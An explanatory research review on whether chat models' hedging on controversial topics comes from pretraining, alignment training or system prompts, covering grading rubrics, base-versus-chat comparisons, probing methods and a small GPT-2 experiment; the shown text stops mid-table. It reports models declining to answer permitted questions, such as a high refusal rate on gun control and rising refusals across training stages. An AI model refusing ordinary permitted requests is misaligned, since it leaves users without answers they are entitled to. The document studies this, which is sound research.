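# Where chat models' hedging on controversial topics comes from: pretraining, alignment training or the system prompt

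## What hedging is and what the three explanations predict

When asked whether abortion should be legal or whether a country should admit more immigrants, chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually lay out several positions without choosing one. Researchers call this hedging. The habit could come from three places. Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it from the web, and the model may pick up the habit from writers who hedge. They then train it to behave as an assistant, which may create the habit or strengthen a weak one. Finally, the company that runs the product adds written instructions before every conversation, and may use them to ask for balance. The source matters because anyone who controls the instructions can change them in a minute, but a habit in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stays with the model wherever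 it is used.

### Hedging, refusal, lean and uncertainty

Here are three invented replies to the question "Should abortion be legal?" A one-sided reply might be, "Yes. The decision belongs to the pregnant woman, not to the state." A hedged reply might be, "People disagree deeply about this. Supporters of legal abortion appeal to bodily autonomy, opponents to the moral status of the fetus, and many people hold positions in between." A refusal might be, "I'm not able to discuss this topic."

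A model hedges when it responds to a contested question by giving several perspectives, adding caveats or declining to offer an opinion, instead of taking a position. It refuses when it declines to answer the question or do the task at all. A reader who asks about abortion learns a fair amount about the debate from a hedged reply but nothing from a refusal.

Political lean is the side a model's answers favour when they take a position. Here, only the one-sided "Yes" gives any evidence of lean. A firm "No" would suggest the opposite lean but contain just as little hedging, so a test of lean may be useless as a test of hedging. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, makes this point about the political questionnaires that researchers often give to models. If the only options are "agree" and "disagree", a model that would have hedged in open conversation has to pick a side and can look partisan.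 OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring free-form replies on five axes, including opinions the model presents as its own, coverage that leaves out one side, and unjustified refusals.

Factual uncertainty is also different from hedging, though the two are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. If a user asks how many abortions took place in 1890 and the model replies that estimates vary because few records survive, the uncertainty comes from missing evidence. Missing evidence doesn't explain the hedged reply about legality, since someone could know every relevant fact and still face the moral dispute. Some researchers nonetheless use "hedging" for any softened claim. Under the rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), graders give hedging points for phrases like "I think", "might" and "it depends". "I think abortion should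 probably be legal" would earn points although it takes a side, and a list of arguments for and against without such phrases might earn few.

The reply "I'd rather not give a personal view, but here are the main arguments" is hedging by the definition above, but some studies would call it a refusal. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) counts any answer without a position as a refusal. *MillStone* (2025), a test of models' open-mindedness, also uses "refusal" for declining to take a stance. It reports an 83.3% refusal rate for Claude Opus 4 on gun control, while the other models averaged 0.2% across topics. Because the 83.3% counts replies that took no stance, some of them may have discussed gun control at length.

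Outright refusal tends to be rarer than hedging when researchers score them separately. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 Swedish political issues. GPT's responses were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the issues, Claude's on 31 and DeepSeek's on 11. No model gave mostly refusals on any neutrally worded issue.

### Scoring hedging

Hedging comes in degrees, so researchers usually have another language model grade it against written instructions. One published rubric comes from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), and *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of AI graders by researchers at Meta, reprints it. The grader looks for opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, and then picks a rating:

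1. The response puts one perspective directly, with no qualification.
2. It is mostly direct, with one minor caveat.
3. The main argument is clear but carries several caveats or a brief mention of the other side.
4. Heavy qualification and serious attention to other perspectives weaken the argument a good deal.
5. Competing views and caveats pile up until a reader can hardly find a position.

The one-sided reply about abortion would get a 1 and the hedged reply a 5. The flat refusal doesn't fit naturally on this scale, so Anthropic grades refusal separately, from 1 for doing what the user asked to 5 for declining without offering anything else. It tells the grader to ignore caveats when scoring refusal. The scales can still overlap, because a response that skips the task but provides other useful content gets a 4 for refusal, and a balanced survey in reply to "Would you support this position?"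 could fit that description.

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes to the test, explains how ratings are converted to percentages. Each test item is a pair of prompts that take opposite sides of an issue. For each response, Anthropic adds the probabilities that the grader assigns to ratings of 4 and 5. It then averages the sums over the pair and applies a cut-off of 0.5. Responses at 0.7 and 0.5 average 0.6, so that pair counts as hedged. On this measure, Grok 4 hedged 34% of the time and almost never refused, while Llama 4 hedged 31% of the time and refused 9% of the time. These percentages don't measure how often the models hedge on plain questions, because many of the 1,350 prompt pairs ask for a persuasive essay or a funny story that argues for one side. Adding a caveat to a requested essay is different from staying neutral on an open question.

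The percentages also depend on the grader. Anthropic had to lower Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to bring its hedging verdicts into line with GPT-5's, but made no such correction for refusal or even-handedness. The two graders' overall hedging scores for the models still correlated at 0.76, so comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates. Rerunning the same grader is less of a concern. In *Jagged Judges*, nine grader models changed their yes-or-no hedging verdicts in only 0.1% of identical reruns. When another model argued against the verdicts for up to ten turns, 64% of them flipped, but ordinary benchmarks don't include such arguments.

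### From base model to chat product

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. It may not answer a question, and Timoneda's example is "What is the capital of France?", which a base model is likely to follow with "What is the capital of Germany?", as a quiz sheet would. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then continues with loosely related facts and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

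Alignment training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. According to Lambert, early recipes used about 10,000 examples and Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models. If the example answers to political questions are hedged, the model learns to hedge by imitating them.

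Preference optimization comes next and trains the model on comparisons of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chat model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. If raters prefer balanced answers to partisan ones, the model can learn to hedge at this stage even if nobody has written a hedged example.

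Many recent training recipes add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a fixed rule, rather than a reward model, checks the answer (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). Olmo 3 Instruct, which is unusually well documented, went through pretraining and two further rounds of general training, then SFT on reasoning examples, SFT on instructions, DPO and finally verifiable rewards (*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, 2026). No rule can check an answer about abortion, so the last stage has no obvious way to reward hedging directly. Other developers skip reinforcement learning, as Tam notes Meta did for Llama 3.1, so "alignment training" is a safer general term than "RLHF".

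Recent base models may have been pretrained on data that includes the output of earlier chat models. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text, and warns that nobody can rule it out for Llama or Mistral. A recent base model that hedges might therefore have learned to do so from the output of a chat model whose own hedging came from alignment training.

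At deployment, the developer or an operator (a company that builds a product on the model) adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's first message. This changes the model's input but not its weights. Researchers can remove the system prompt from an open-weight model and ask the question again, but they often cannot do this with a consumer product. Timoneda concludes that outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

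### Looking inside the model

Researchers can use the numbers inside a model as evidence, as well as its answers. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, an activation has 4,096 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property of the text varies, and a probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict that property from activations. Tam uses a probe trained to separate tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. It multiplies each entry of an activation *h* by the matching entry of the direction *w* and adds the products to get a score, *s* = *h* · *w*. Positive scores indicate Republican-leaning text and negative scores Democratic-leaning text.

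An account of hedging needs a controversy direction, which separates contested topics from uncontested ones, rather than a partisan direction, which separates the two sides of a dispute. "Abortion is murder" and "abortion is a right" should be far apart on a partisan direction but close together on a controversy direction, with "granite is hard" far from both. Even a very accurate probe only shows that the activations contain this information. Researchers test whether the information affects the answer by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model writes and comparing the output with and without it.

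### The three explanations

On the creation account, alignment training gives the model a tendency to hedge that it did not have before, because the example answers are balanced on contested questions and raters reward balance. On the amplification account, the base model already hedges sometimes, having learned to from encyclopaedias, textbooks and exam essays, and alignment training makes it hedge much more often. On the system-prompt account, the instructions at the top of the conversation produce the hedging, and the weights contribute little beyond a general ability to follow instructions. An independent researcher asked roughly this question in a small experiment on GPT-2, an early base model.

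Lambert uses the term "elicitation interpretation" for the general idea behind amplification, that post-training amplifies valuable behaviours the base model already has. He offers it as an intuition for why benchmark scores rise so much when the base model is unchanged, and reading it as a finding about political answers would go beyond what he claims.

All three accounts can be true of the same model, so the sensible question is how much each cause contributes. Anthropic, for example, says it trains Claude on character traits that favour balance and also instructs it to be balanced in the system prompt. The causes also interact, because a system prompt works best on a model that has learned in alignment training to follow instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reached a similarly mixed answer on a related question, whether the direction that marks assistant-like behaviour forms during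 alignment training or before it. Evidence from two model families suggested that the direction comes mainly from helpful human characters in the base model and later gains other associations, such as being an AI.

### What "already present" can mean

Creation and amplification disagree about whether the base model has the habit already, and people use that phrase in at least three senses.

The pretraining explanation can mean that the base model distinguishes contested topics from others. Its activations would then differ consistently between topics like "abortion" and "granite", and a probe could find a direction that represents controversy. This would not imply that the model hedges, since it could use the same information to predict that an angry argument is coming.

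"Already present" can mean that the base model writes a hedged answer in a suitable context. If given the start of a page laid out like a debate guide, it will probably continue in the same style, since it was trained to predict such pages. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) discusses a similar view, in which a base model is a predictor and the assistant is one character that a prompt or further training can bring out. In this sense, hedging is already present in almost any competent base model, and the creation account is false nearly by definition.

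It can also mean that the base model hedges by default, when asked a contested question with nothing in the prompt that calls for balance. This is a much stronger claim. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark that draws on politicians' social media posts, found that 3.1% of responses from the base version of Google's Gemma were neutral, compared with 22.1% from the chat version. Hedging has to be counted in single replies, because a base model that argues for abortion rights in half of its samples and against them in the other half never hedges, even though its stances are perfectly balanced overall.

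The creation account is worth debating only as a claim about defaults. On this account, the base model can produce hedged text but seldom does, and alignment training makes hedging the default on contested topics. In the strongest version of the amplification account, a contested topic already makes hedged text more likely in the base model, and alignment training increases that likelihood further. The table gives each account in its pure form.

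| Explanation | Base model | Chat model without a system prompt | Chat model with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training creates hedging | Rarely hedges by default, and no more on contested topics than on others | Hedges on contested topics | Hedges about as much, unless the prompt asks for something else |
| Alignment training amplifies hedging | Hedges some of the time, and more on contested topics than on others | Hedges on the same topics, much more often | Hedges about as much, unless the prompt asks for something else |
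| The system prompt produces hedging | Rarely hedges by default | Rarely hedges | Hedges when the prompt asks for balance, and stops when that instruction goes |

The cleanest way to test whether the system prompt causes hedging is to remove it. Chat models should behave nearly the same whether alignment training creates hedging or amplifies hedging learned in pretraining, so the evidence that separates these two explanations has to come from base models. That evidence can be hard to collect because a base model may respond to a bare question by writing another question.

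## Comparing the answers of base models and chat models

One way to find out what alignment training adds is to put the same political questions to a base model and to the chat model made from it. Several groups have done this, mostly to learn which side the models favour. Their results agree fairly well that base models score near the political centre and chat models score further left. These scores are not enough to show that base models are neutral and that alignment training makes them partisan, a conclusion that would conflict with how ChatGPT answers a question about abortion. Most of the apparent conflict comes from what a central score means and which answers the tests allow.

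### Base models near the centre

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models had to answer "support" or "oppose" to policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of US voters. Each version answered each question ten times, five times with "support" listed first and five times with "oppose" first. The researchers then placed each version's most common answers on a left-right scale calculated from the voters' answers.

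On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 on this scale, and the three chat models scored around −2.75. The Qwen and Falcon base models scored within about a point of voters who identify with neither party, but the Llama base model, at −1.73, was already between the weak and the strong Democrats. Alignment training moved Qwen to the left by 3.4 points, Falcon by 2.9 and Llama by 1.0. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively.

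The researchers also tested Mistral Nemo but left it out of the analysis because its base version supported every policy when "support" came first and opposed every policy when "oppose" came first. Averaging the two orders would have made it look perfectly centrist, even though its answers didn't depend on the questions. The other three base models gave the same most common answer in both orders for more than 85% of questions.

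Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, got a similar result from mostly free-text answers. They gave four base models and seven chat models 89 political statements, along with a politically opposite version of each, and asked for a response in ten different ways. A classifier labelled the replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), the base models all scored around zero, and the chat models in the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families scored further left. However, the base models' scores were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt was "Please respond to the provided statement."

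In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by picking answers at random. On average, 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer, compared with 11% for 24 chat models. When Rozado checked his automatic grader by hand, he agreed with it on 93% of the chat replies he sampled but only 56% of the base replies. He called the base results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive", which still seems right.

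The base models' central position may be partly an artefact of questionnaires. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) also scored the text that models wrote when he asked for policy recommendations and comments on public figures. The base models leaned mildly left on those measures and were centrist only on the questionnaires. He suspects that incoherent answers add noise to the questionnaire scores. Such noise, if random, would pull the scores toward the middle.

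### Why a central score is not hedging

Suppose a researcher asks two models 100 times each whether the country should admit more immigrants. She scores an answer +1 if it supports the idea, −1 if it opposes it and 0 if it hedges. The first model gives 50 supporting answers and 50 opposing ones, so its mean score is (50 − 50)/100 = 0. The second model hedges every time, so its mean is also 0. Judged by their means alone, both models look neutral, even though every answer from the first takes a side.

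The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, distinguishes the two models. Every answer from the divided model is 1 away from the mean, so its variance is 1. The hedging model always scores 0, so its variance is 0. Low variance alone doesn't prove hedging, because a model that always supports immigration also has a variance of 0.

| 100 answers | Mean | Variance | Hedged share |
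|---|---|---|---|
| 50 support, 50 oppose | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 25 support, 25 oppose, 50 hedge | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 100 hedge | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 support | 1 | 0 | 0% |

There is a simple relation between the columns. Since +1 and −1 both square to 1, while 0 squares to 0, the average of the squared scores is the share of answers that take a side. That average also equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so:

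hedged share = 1 − variance − mean²

Readers can therefore calculate the share of hedged answers if a study reports both the mean and the variance on this three-way scoring, but not from the mean alone.

In real data, similar averages can hide different rates of neutral replies. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations from ChatGPT logs, replayed the users' questions to five newer models, and had three judge models label every reply as liberal, conservative or neutral. The original ChatGPT replies were 12.8% liberal, 6.5% conservative and 80.8% neutral. The replies from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were 20.4% liberal, 13.4% conservative and 66.2% neutral. Liberal replies outnumber conservative ones by about the same margin in both cases, so the two look equally moderate on average, even though fewer of Grok's replies were neutral. With liberal replies scored +1, neutral ones 0 and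 conservative ones −1, the variances are about 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for Grok.

The score that Faulborn and colleagues used also fails to distinguish neutral answers from an even split between agreement and disagreement. For the statements associated with one side, they count the answers that agree (*A*), disagree (*D*) or stay neutral (*N*), and calculate (*A* − *D*)/(*A* + *D* + *N*). Fifty agreements and fifty disagreements give 0, and so do a hundred neutral answers. GPT-4 scored close to the centre in their test, as the base models did, and they took this as a sign of its impartiality. They may be right about GPT-4, but Rozado thought the base models in his own study had scored near the centre because answers on both sides cancelled out.

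Answer probabilities also need to be compared carefully. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) dealt with incoherent answers from base models by putting examples in the prompt. Each prompt contained a Swiss politician's yes-or-no answers to 60 policy questions, and the model had to predict the same politician's answer to one more. The researchers repeated this for 192 members of parliament and seven target questions, recording the probability of "yes" each time and leaving out a few cases where the politician had answered "neutral".

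| Model | Average probability of "yes" | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57.8% | 23.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 44.4% | 38.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 55.2% | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat | 50.4% | 41.0 points |

The larger base model mostly gave "yes" and "no" nearly equal chances. The chat version's average prediction was nearly the same, but its individual predictions tended to be close to certain, either "yes" or "no". A model that gives "yes" a 55% chance still produces a flat "yes" in a little more than half of sampled answers and a flat "no" in the rest, just like the divided model above, so these results don't show that the base model hedges and alignment training stops it.

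The chat model's task was to predict somebody else's answer, so the wide spread doesn't mean the model is opinionated either. The 70B chat model predicted 83.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 54.5% for its base version, so some of the extra confidence was justified. A narrow spread can also be meaningless. The base version of OLMo, an open model, had a standard deviation of zero because it answered "no" every time.

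### What forced-choice and open questions can show

When a model can answer only "support" or "oppose", the hedged share is always zero and the formula above becomes variance = 1 − mean². The variance then measures only how lopsided the answers are. Aldahoul and colleagues calculated it across the survey questions, scoring conservative answers +1 and liberal answers −1. The median voter has a variance of about 0.79, and the base models were at least that mixed. The chat versions fell to about the level of strong partisans, who average 0.61, which means that about 81% of answers are on one side. So alignment training makes a model look more decided in this format, and it would do so even if the chat model hedged on every question when allowed to.

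There are signs that many chat models would avoid taking positions if the prompt didn't push them to. The standard prompt in the same study told the models to pretend to be a US voter. Removing that instruction changed little, but when the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM", several models stopped taking positions. Rozado found that 33% of GPT-4's replies to his questionnaires and 31% of those from Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, were invalid, mostly because the models often said they had no political preferences. His script then repeated the question up to ten times until it got a usable answer. Repeating the question is reasonable in a study of political lean, but it discards the replies most relevant to hedging. When he removed the closing line that pushed models to choose, lowered the randomness and allowed longer replies, the chat models' average rate of invalid replies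 rose from 11% to 20%.

Refusal can partly indicate hedging on such tests, because a model that must choose a number from a scale can't set out both sides. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 3 32B survey questions on subjects such as gay rights and domestic violence at successive stages of alignment training. The model declined to give a scale answer 9.3% of the time after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after the final reinforcement learning stage. As in *MillStone*, the count doesn't separate hedged replies from flat refusals. Rates for base models are even harder to interpret, because a model that replies without a number may just have failed to follow the format.

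Hedging is easier to measure when models can choose a neutral answer. *Whose Side Are You On?* let models respond to politicians' posts with "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure", and the share of neutral answers rose with alignment training in all three model families tested. It rose from 0% to 11.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% in Qwen 2.5 14B, in addition to the rise in Gemma 3 12B already described. The researchers suggest that this reflects developers' efforts to make their models more neutral.

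The same study compared each model's answers across five wordings of the question. Agreement among Gemma's answers fell from 60.8% in the base version to 49.5% in the chat version. Excluding "neutral" and "not sure" answers, agreement was nearly the same in both versions (67.8% for base and 68.2% for chat). Much of the chat model's extra inconsistency therefore came from switching between taking a side and giving a neutral or unsure answer, and little came from changing sides.

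These results are compatible with the leftward shift, since alignment training can make more of the answers neutral and also push the rest to the left. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* warned that the base models' pretraining data might include chat models' output. Any such output should have raised the base models' share of neutral answers, but they still chose "neutral" about 5% of the time or less.

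Still, an answer labeled "neutral" is only a weak form of hedging, and most of the chat models' answers to the multiple-choice questions weren't neutral. Neutral answers were much more common with open questions. In the replayed ChatGPT conversations, 64% to 81% of replies counted as neutral, depending on the model. These figures should be discounted somewhat as a measure of hedging, because plain factual answers without a political slant also count as neutral, and the three judges agreed only modestly.

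Chat models also hedge when the user has asked for one side of an issue. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how often models volunteered caveats or counterarguments in that situation. The rate was 27% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 37% for GPT-5.5 and 42% for Claude Opus 4.7.

A forced-choice test can show which way a model leans when it has to pick, and the model's refusal rate roughly indicates how much it hedges. To measure hedging directly, researchers have to let the base and chat models write freely and then grade the replies for balance, but it is hard to get a base model to answer at all.

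### Balanced answers in free text

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, come closest to a direct test. They used 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and collected five answers per question from the 7B base and chat versions of Llama 2. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". "Both" meant the answer presented both perspectives, which counts as hedging here. "Other" covered replies that were off topic or didn't answer.

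Most of the base model's answers were a plain "yes" or "no", and relatively few were "both", which became the chat model's usual answer. The chat model's stance was also much more consistent than the base model's when the same question was asked again. Lake and colleagues describe this as a change in where the range of views appears, from across repeated samples of the base model to within a single reply from the chat model. Tam's paired completions show much the same pattern. A base model continues "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", while a chat model offers a neutral summary.

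This is good evidence that base models rarely hedge by default, but it has three weaknesses. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412, and a short answer has less room for a second perspective, so brevity may explain some of the base model's lower rate. The questions also differ in kind. One asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting both sides of that question is different from staying neutral on abortion. Finally, the comparison covers only Llama 2, a small model from 2023, although the multiple-choice results from the newer Llama, Gemma and Qwen models are similar, which makes it less likely that Llama 2 was unusual.

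### Prompting base models to behave like assistants

If base models can hedge but seldom do, the right context should get them to hedge without further training. Lake and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompt Lin and colleagues designed to make a base model respond like an assistant. It puts three example questions with human-written answers before the new question.

On the controversial questions, the three examples lengthened the base model's answers from 37 words to 203. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness at 2.21 out of 5 without the examples and 4.00 with them, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. The prompted model also became more consistent in its stance. Lake and colleagues report that "aligned" models shifted markedly toward "both" answers, and they appear to include the prompted base model in that group along with the chat model.

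Lake and colleagues then tried to imitate chat models more closely. Some versions of the prompt used the chat model's own answers as examples, and some included hints about the content of the desired answer. With the best combination, the base model's responses were as similar to those of chat models as the chat models' responses were to each other. Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can reliably bring out an ability, it is reasonable to say that the model already has it. They see their results as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the conjecture that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that alignment training mostly makes assistant-like responses more likely.

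This supports amplification of hedging only in the weak sense that a base model can hedge in a suitable context, which was never much in doubt. The imitation experiment measured how similar responses were overall to those of chat models, not how balanced they were, and a hint about the content reveals part of the answer.

The examples in a prompt may also produce the behaviour they are supposed to reveal. If a prompt contains three long, careful, many-sided answers, a base model will tend to write a fourth. Haller and colleagues found evidence that base models copy the format of example answers. Without examples, "yes" and "no" usually weren't among the Llama base models' ten most likely next tokens. With 60 answered questions in the prompt, the models concentrated their probability on those two words. Randomly assigned answers made the results about as stable as the politicians' real answers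 did, so much of the added stability came from the format. Examples full of caveats probably lead to answers with caveats in the same way.

Hedging on abortion would be more informative if the base model had been prompted with only short, direct answers about cooking or geology. The model couldn't have copied the balance from those examples, so it must already have associated balanced answers with contested topics, or perhaps with the assistant role.

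The stance comparison shows that the base model seldom presents both sides of a controversial question. The strongest version of the amplification account requires that the model do so more often on controversial questions than on ordinary ones. The comparison can't test this, because Lake and colleagues ran it only on the controversial questions.

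## Controversy and refusal directions inside base models

A base model that seldom hedges may still process contested topics differently from other topics. The strongest version of the amplification account depends on such a difference, which might show up in the model's activations. The evidence so far is weak for controversy and much stronger for refusal, the most similar behaviour researchers have traced in base models.

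### The GPT-2 experiment

The independent researcher mentioned earlier asked whether GPT-2 represents politically controversial topics differently from topics that are controversial but not political. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough to inspect easily. The researcher wrote 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". Five were politically controversial, five morally controversial, five neutral and abstract, and five neutral and concrete.

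The most likely next words showed nothing of interest. That may only reflect the prompts, since a word like "a" or "not" can follow "is" whatever the subject. The researcher then took the activation at the last token of each prompt and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the activation *a*. The result is 1 if two activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Every pair of prompts had such similar activations that no grouping was visible. The researcher suspected that this was due to the shared wording, since every prompt ends in "is" and so the activations share a large part unrelated to the topic.

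To take out the common part, the researcher averaged the 20 activations and subtracted the average from each of them, a step known as mean-centring. If *h*ᵢ is the activation for prompt *i*, the centred activation is:

*c*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ − (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₂₀)/20

The researcher compared the centred activations in the last of GPT-2's 12 layers, and this time some groups appeared, but they mainly separated abstract, social things from concrete, physical ones, not controversial things from uncontroversial ones. The predicted next words still didn't differ.

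The researcher tentatively suggested that GPT-2 sorts subjects by what kind of thing they are, perhaps because "[Thing] is" looks more like the start of an encyclopaedia article than of a political comment. If so, RLHF may sometimes create a controversy direction instead of using an existing one. The researcher also thought the system prompt might explain most of the hedging that ordinary users see.

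### What mean-centring can reveal and hide

To see why subtracting the mean helps, suppose an activation has only two numbers. Both start at 10 because of the prompt's wording. The first goes up by 2 for abstract subjects and down by 2 for concrete ones, and the second goes up by 1 for contested subjects and down by 1 for uncontested ones.

| Prompt | Activation | After subtracting the mean (10, 10) |
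|---|---|---|
| Socialism is | (12, 11) | (2, 1) |
| Grammar is | (12, 9) | (2, −1) |
| Foie gras is | (8, 11) | (−2, 1) |
| Granite is | (8, 9) | (−2, −1) |

Before the subtraction, the cosine similarities of the six pairs all lie between 0.956 and 0.995, because the shared tens obscure the differences between the subjects. Socialism has a similarity of 0.995 with both grammar and granite. After the subtraction, its similarity is 0.6 with grammar, −0.6 with foie gras and −1 with granite.

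In this toy model, the second number perfectly separates the contested subjects from the uncontested ones. The centred similarities still group subjects by abstractness, putting socialism with grammar and foie gras with granite. This is because similarity scores mostly reflect whichever property varies most, and abstractness varies twice as much here as controversy. GPT-2 could likewise have a controversy direction that the abstract-concrete split hides, so the grouping isn't evidence that such a direction is missing.

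The mean also depends on which prompts go into it. Controversial subjects tend to be abstract or social, so perhaps 15 of the 20 prompts were on the abstract side. If abstract subjects score 1 on some direction and concrete ones −1, the mean is 0.5, and the concrete subjects are three times as far from it (1.5) as the abstract ones (0.5). Concrete prompts can therefore stand out because there are few of them. The experiment included no contested concrete subjects, such as foie gras or wind turbines, which would have helped to separate controversy from abstractness.

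### Whether the result suggests construction

A researcher would have to find a controversy direction in a chat model, but not in its base model, to show that alignment training creates it. The GPT-2 experiment didn't include a chat model. Its negative result is also limited to a small, old model, and a larger base model trained on more political text might well represent controversy even though GPT-2 doesn't.

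The researcher acknowledges several other weaknesses, including the use of only five prompts per group and a single sentence format. The prompts also varied in length, mostly between three and five tokens. GPT-2 adds a different vector to a token at each position, so the final "is" has a different initial vector in a long prompt than in a short one. If the abstract words tended to split into more tokens than the concrete ones, length alone could produce some of the grouping.

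The choice of layer may also matter. The last layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next word, and that prediction was much the same for every prompt. Information about the topic that doesn't help predict that word could be easier to read in earlier layers.

On balance, the experiment gives very little support to either creation or amplification. It does show that abstractness can be mistaken for controversy when topics are chosen carelessly, so later studies have to account for abstractness.

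### What a sound test needs

Training a probe for controversy would be better than relying on overall similarity, but a probe trained on 20 prompts would prove nothing by itself. An activation in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so a linear classifier can almost always find a direction that fits 20 labels, even if the labels are random.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) includes a control for this problem. It trained one classifier on 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched ordinary ones, and others on pairs of harmless subjects, such as food and technology. If a food-versus-technology classifier does as well as the political one, high accuracy isn't evidence that the model treats politics specially. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) found that probes can reach 100% accuracy even on shuffled labels. Those probes fell to chance only when tested on a political category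 absent from their training, where probes trained on the correct labels still scored 91% to 100%. A controversy probe should be tested the same way, for example by training it on questions about abortion and immigration and testing it on questions about the death penalty.

A probe may also rely on telltale words. The probes in *Structured but Silent* (2026) used a model's activations to predict which capabilities a user's request required. With Llama 3.1 8B, they were right 94% of the time on ordinary requests but only 60% of the time on requests with misleading wording. A classifier that only counted words fell from 83% to 39%, so the activations did contain information beyond vocabulary, though less than you would infer from the 94%. A controversy probe could score well by relying on words like "ban" and "rights", so researchers should compare it with a word-counting classifier on prompts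 where those words mislead, such as "the film rights to a children's book".

Even the labels on the prompts can be a strong baseline for a probe to beat. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a classifier predicted whether a model would obey the system prompt or the user when the two conflicted. It reached 80% balanced accuracy using only the type of instruction, the styles involved and the direction of the conflict, without any activations. Probes trained with three standard methods in the same study all separated the outcomes cleanly but found different directions. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can work well on a new dataset even if the two datasets don't share a single direction. So a successful controversy probe would show that information about controversy is available in the activations, but not that the model has a single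 controversy direction.

Researchers also need better topics than "socialism" and "granite". *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025) used 3,556 Wikipedia topics with graded controversy scores. "Copyright" and "theater" count as uncontroversial even though neither is a physical object, and the GPT-2 experiment had too few topics of this kind. "Feminism" and "Pornography" count as controversial, and "Jehovah" and "1956 Winter Olympics" fall in between. After training to predict the scores, DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, identified controversial topics accurately. This shows that text contains enough information to learn controversy from, but training a network for the task can create the signal that researchers are looking for. A probe avoids this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged.

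A convincing study would use several hundred topics, matching the contested and uncontested ones for abstractness, frequency and length in tokens. It would train probes at every layer of a base model, test them on subject areas left out of their training, and repeat the procedure on the chat version. It would then steer both models along the directions learned by the probes and count hedged replies.

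Nobody seems to have published this study. The closest work on base models looks at their outputs. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) ranked the moral topics in a Pew survey by the variance of each model's scores. Divorce, gambling and sex between unmarried adults had the highest variance in both GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, so these models may treat some moral topics as less settled than others. However, the comparison includes no neutral topics, and varied scores are not the same as hedging.

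### Topic, side and response

Besides the controversy and partisan directions described earlier, a model may have a direction for hedging itself. Finding each one requires a different comparison.

| Direction | What the researcher compares | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Controversy | Contested and uncontested topics | Abstractness, length and style of wording |
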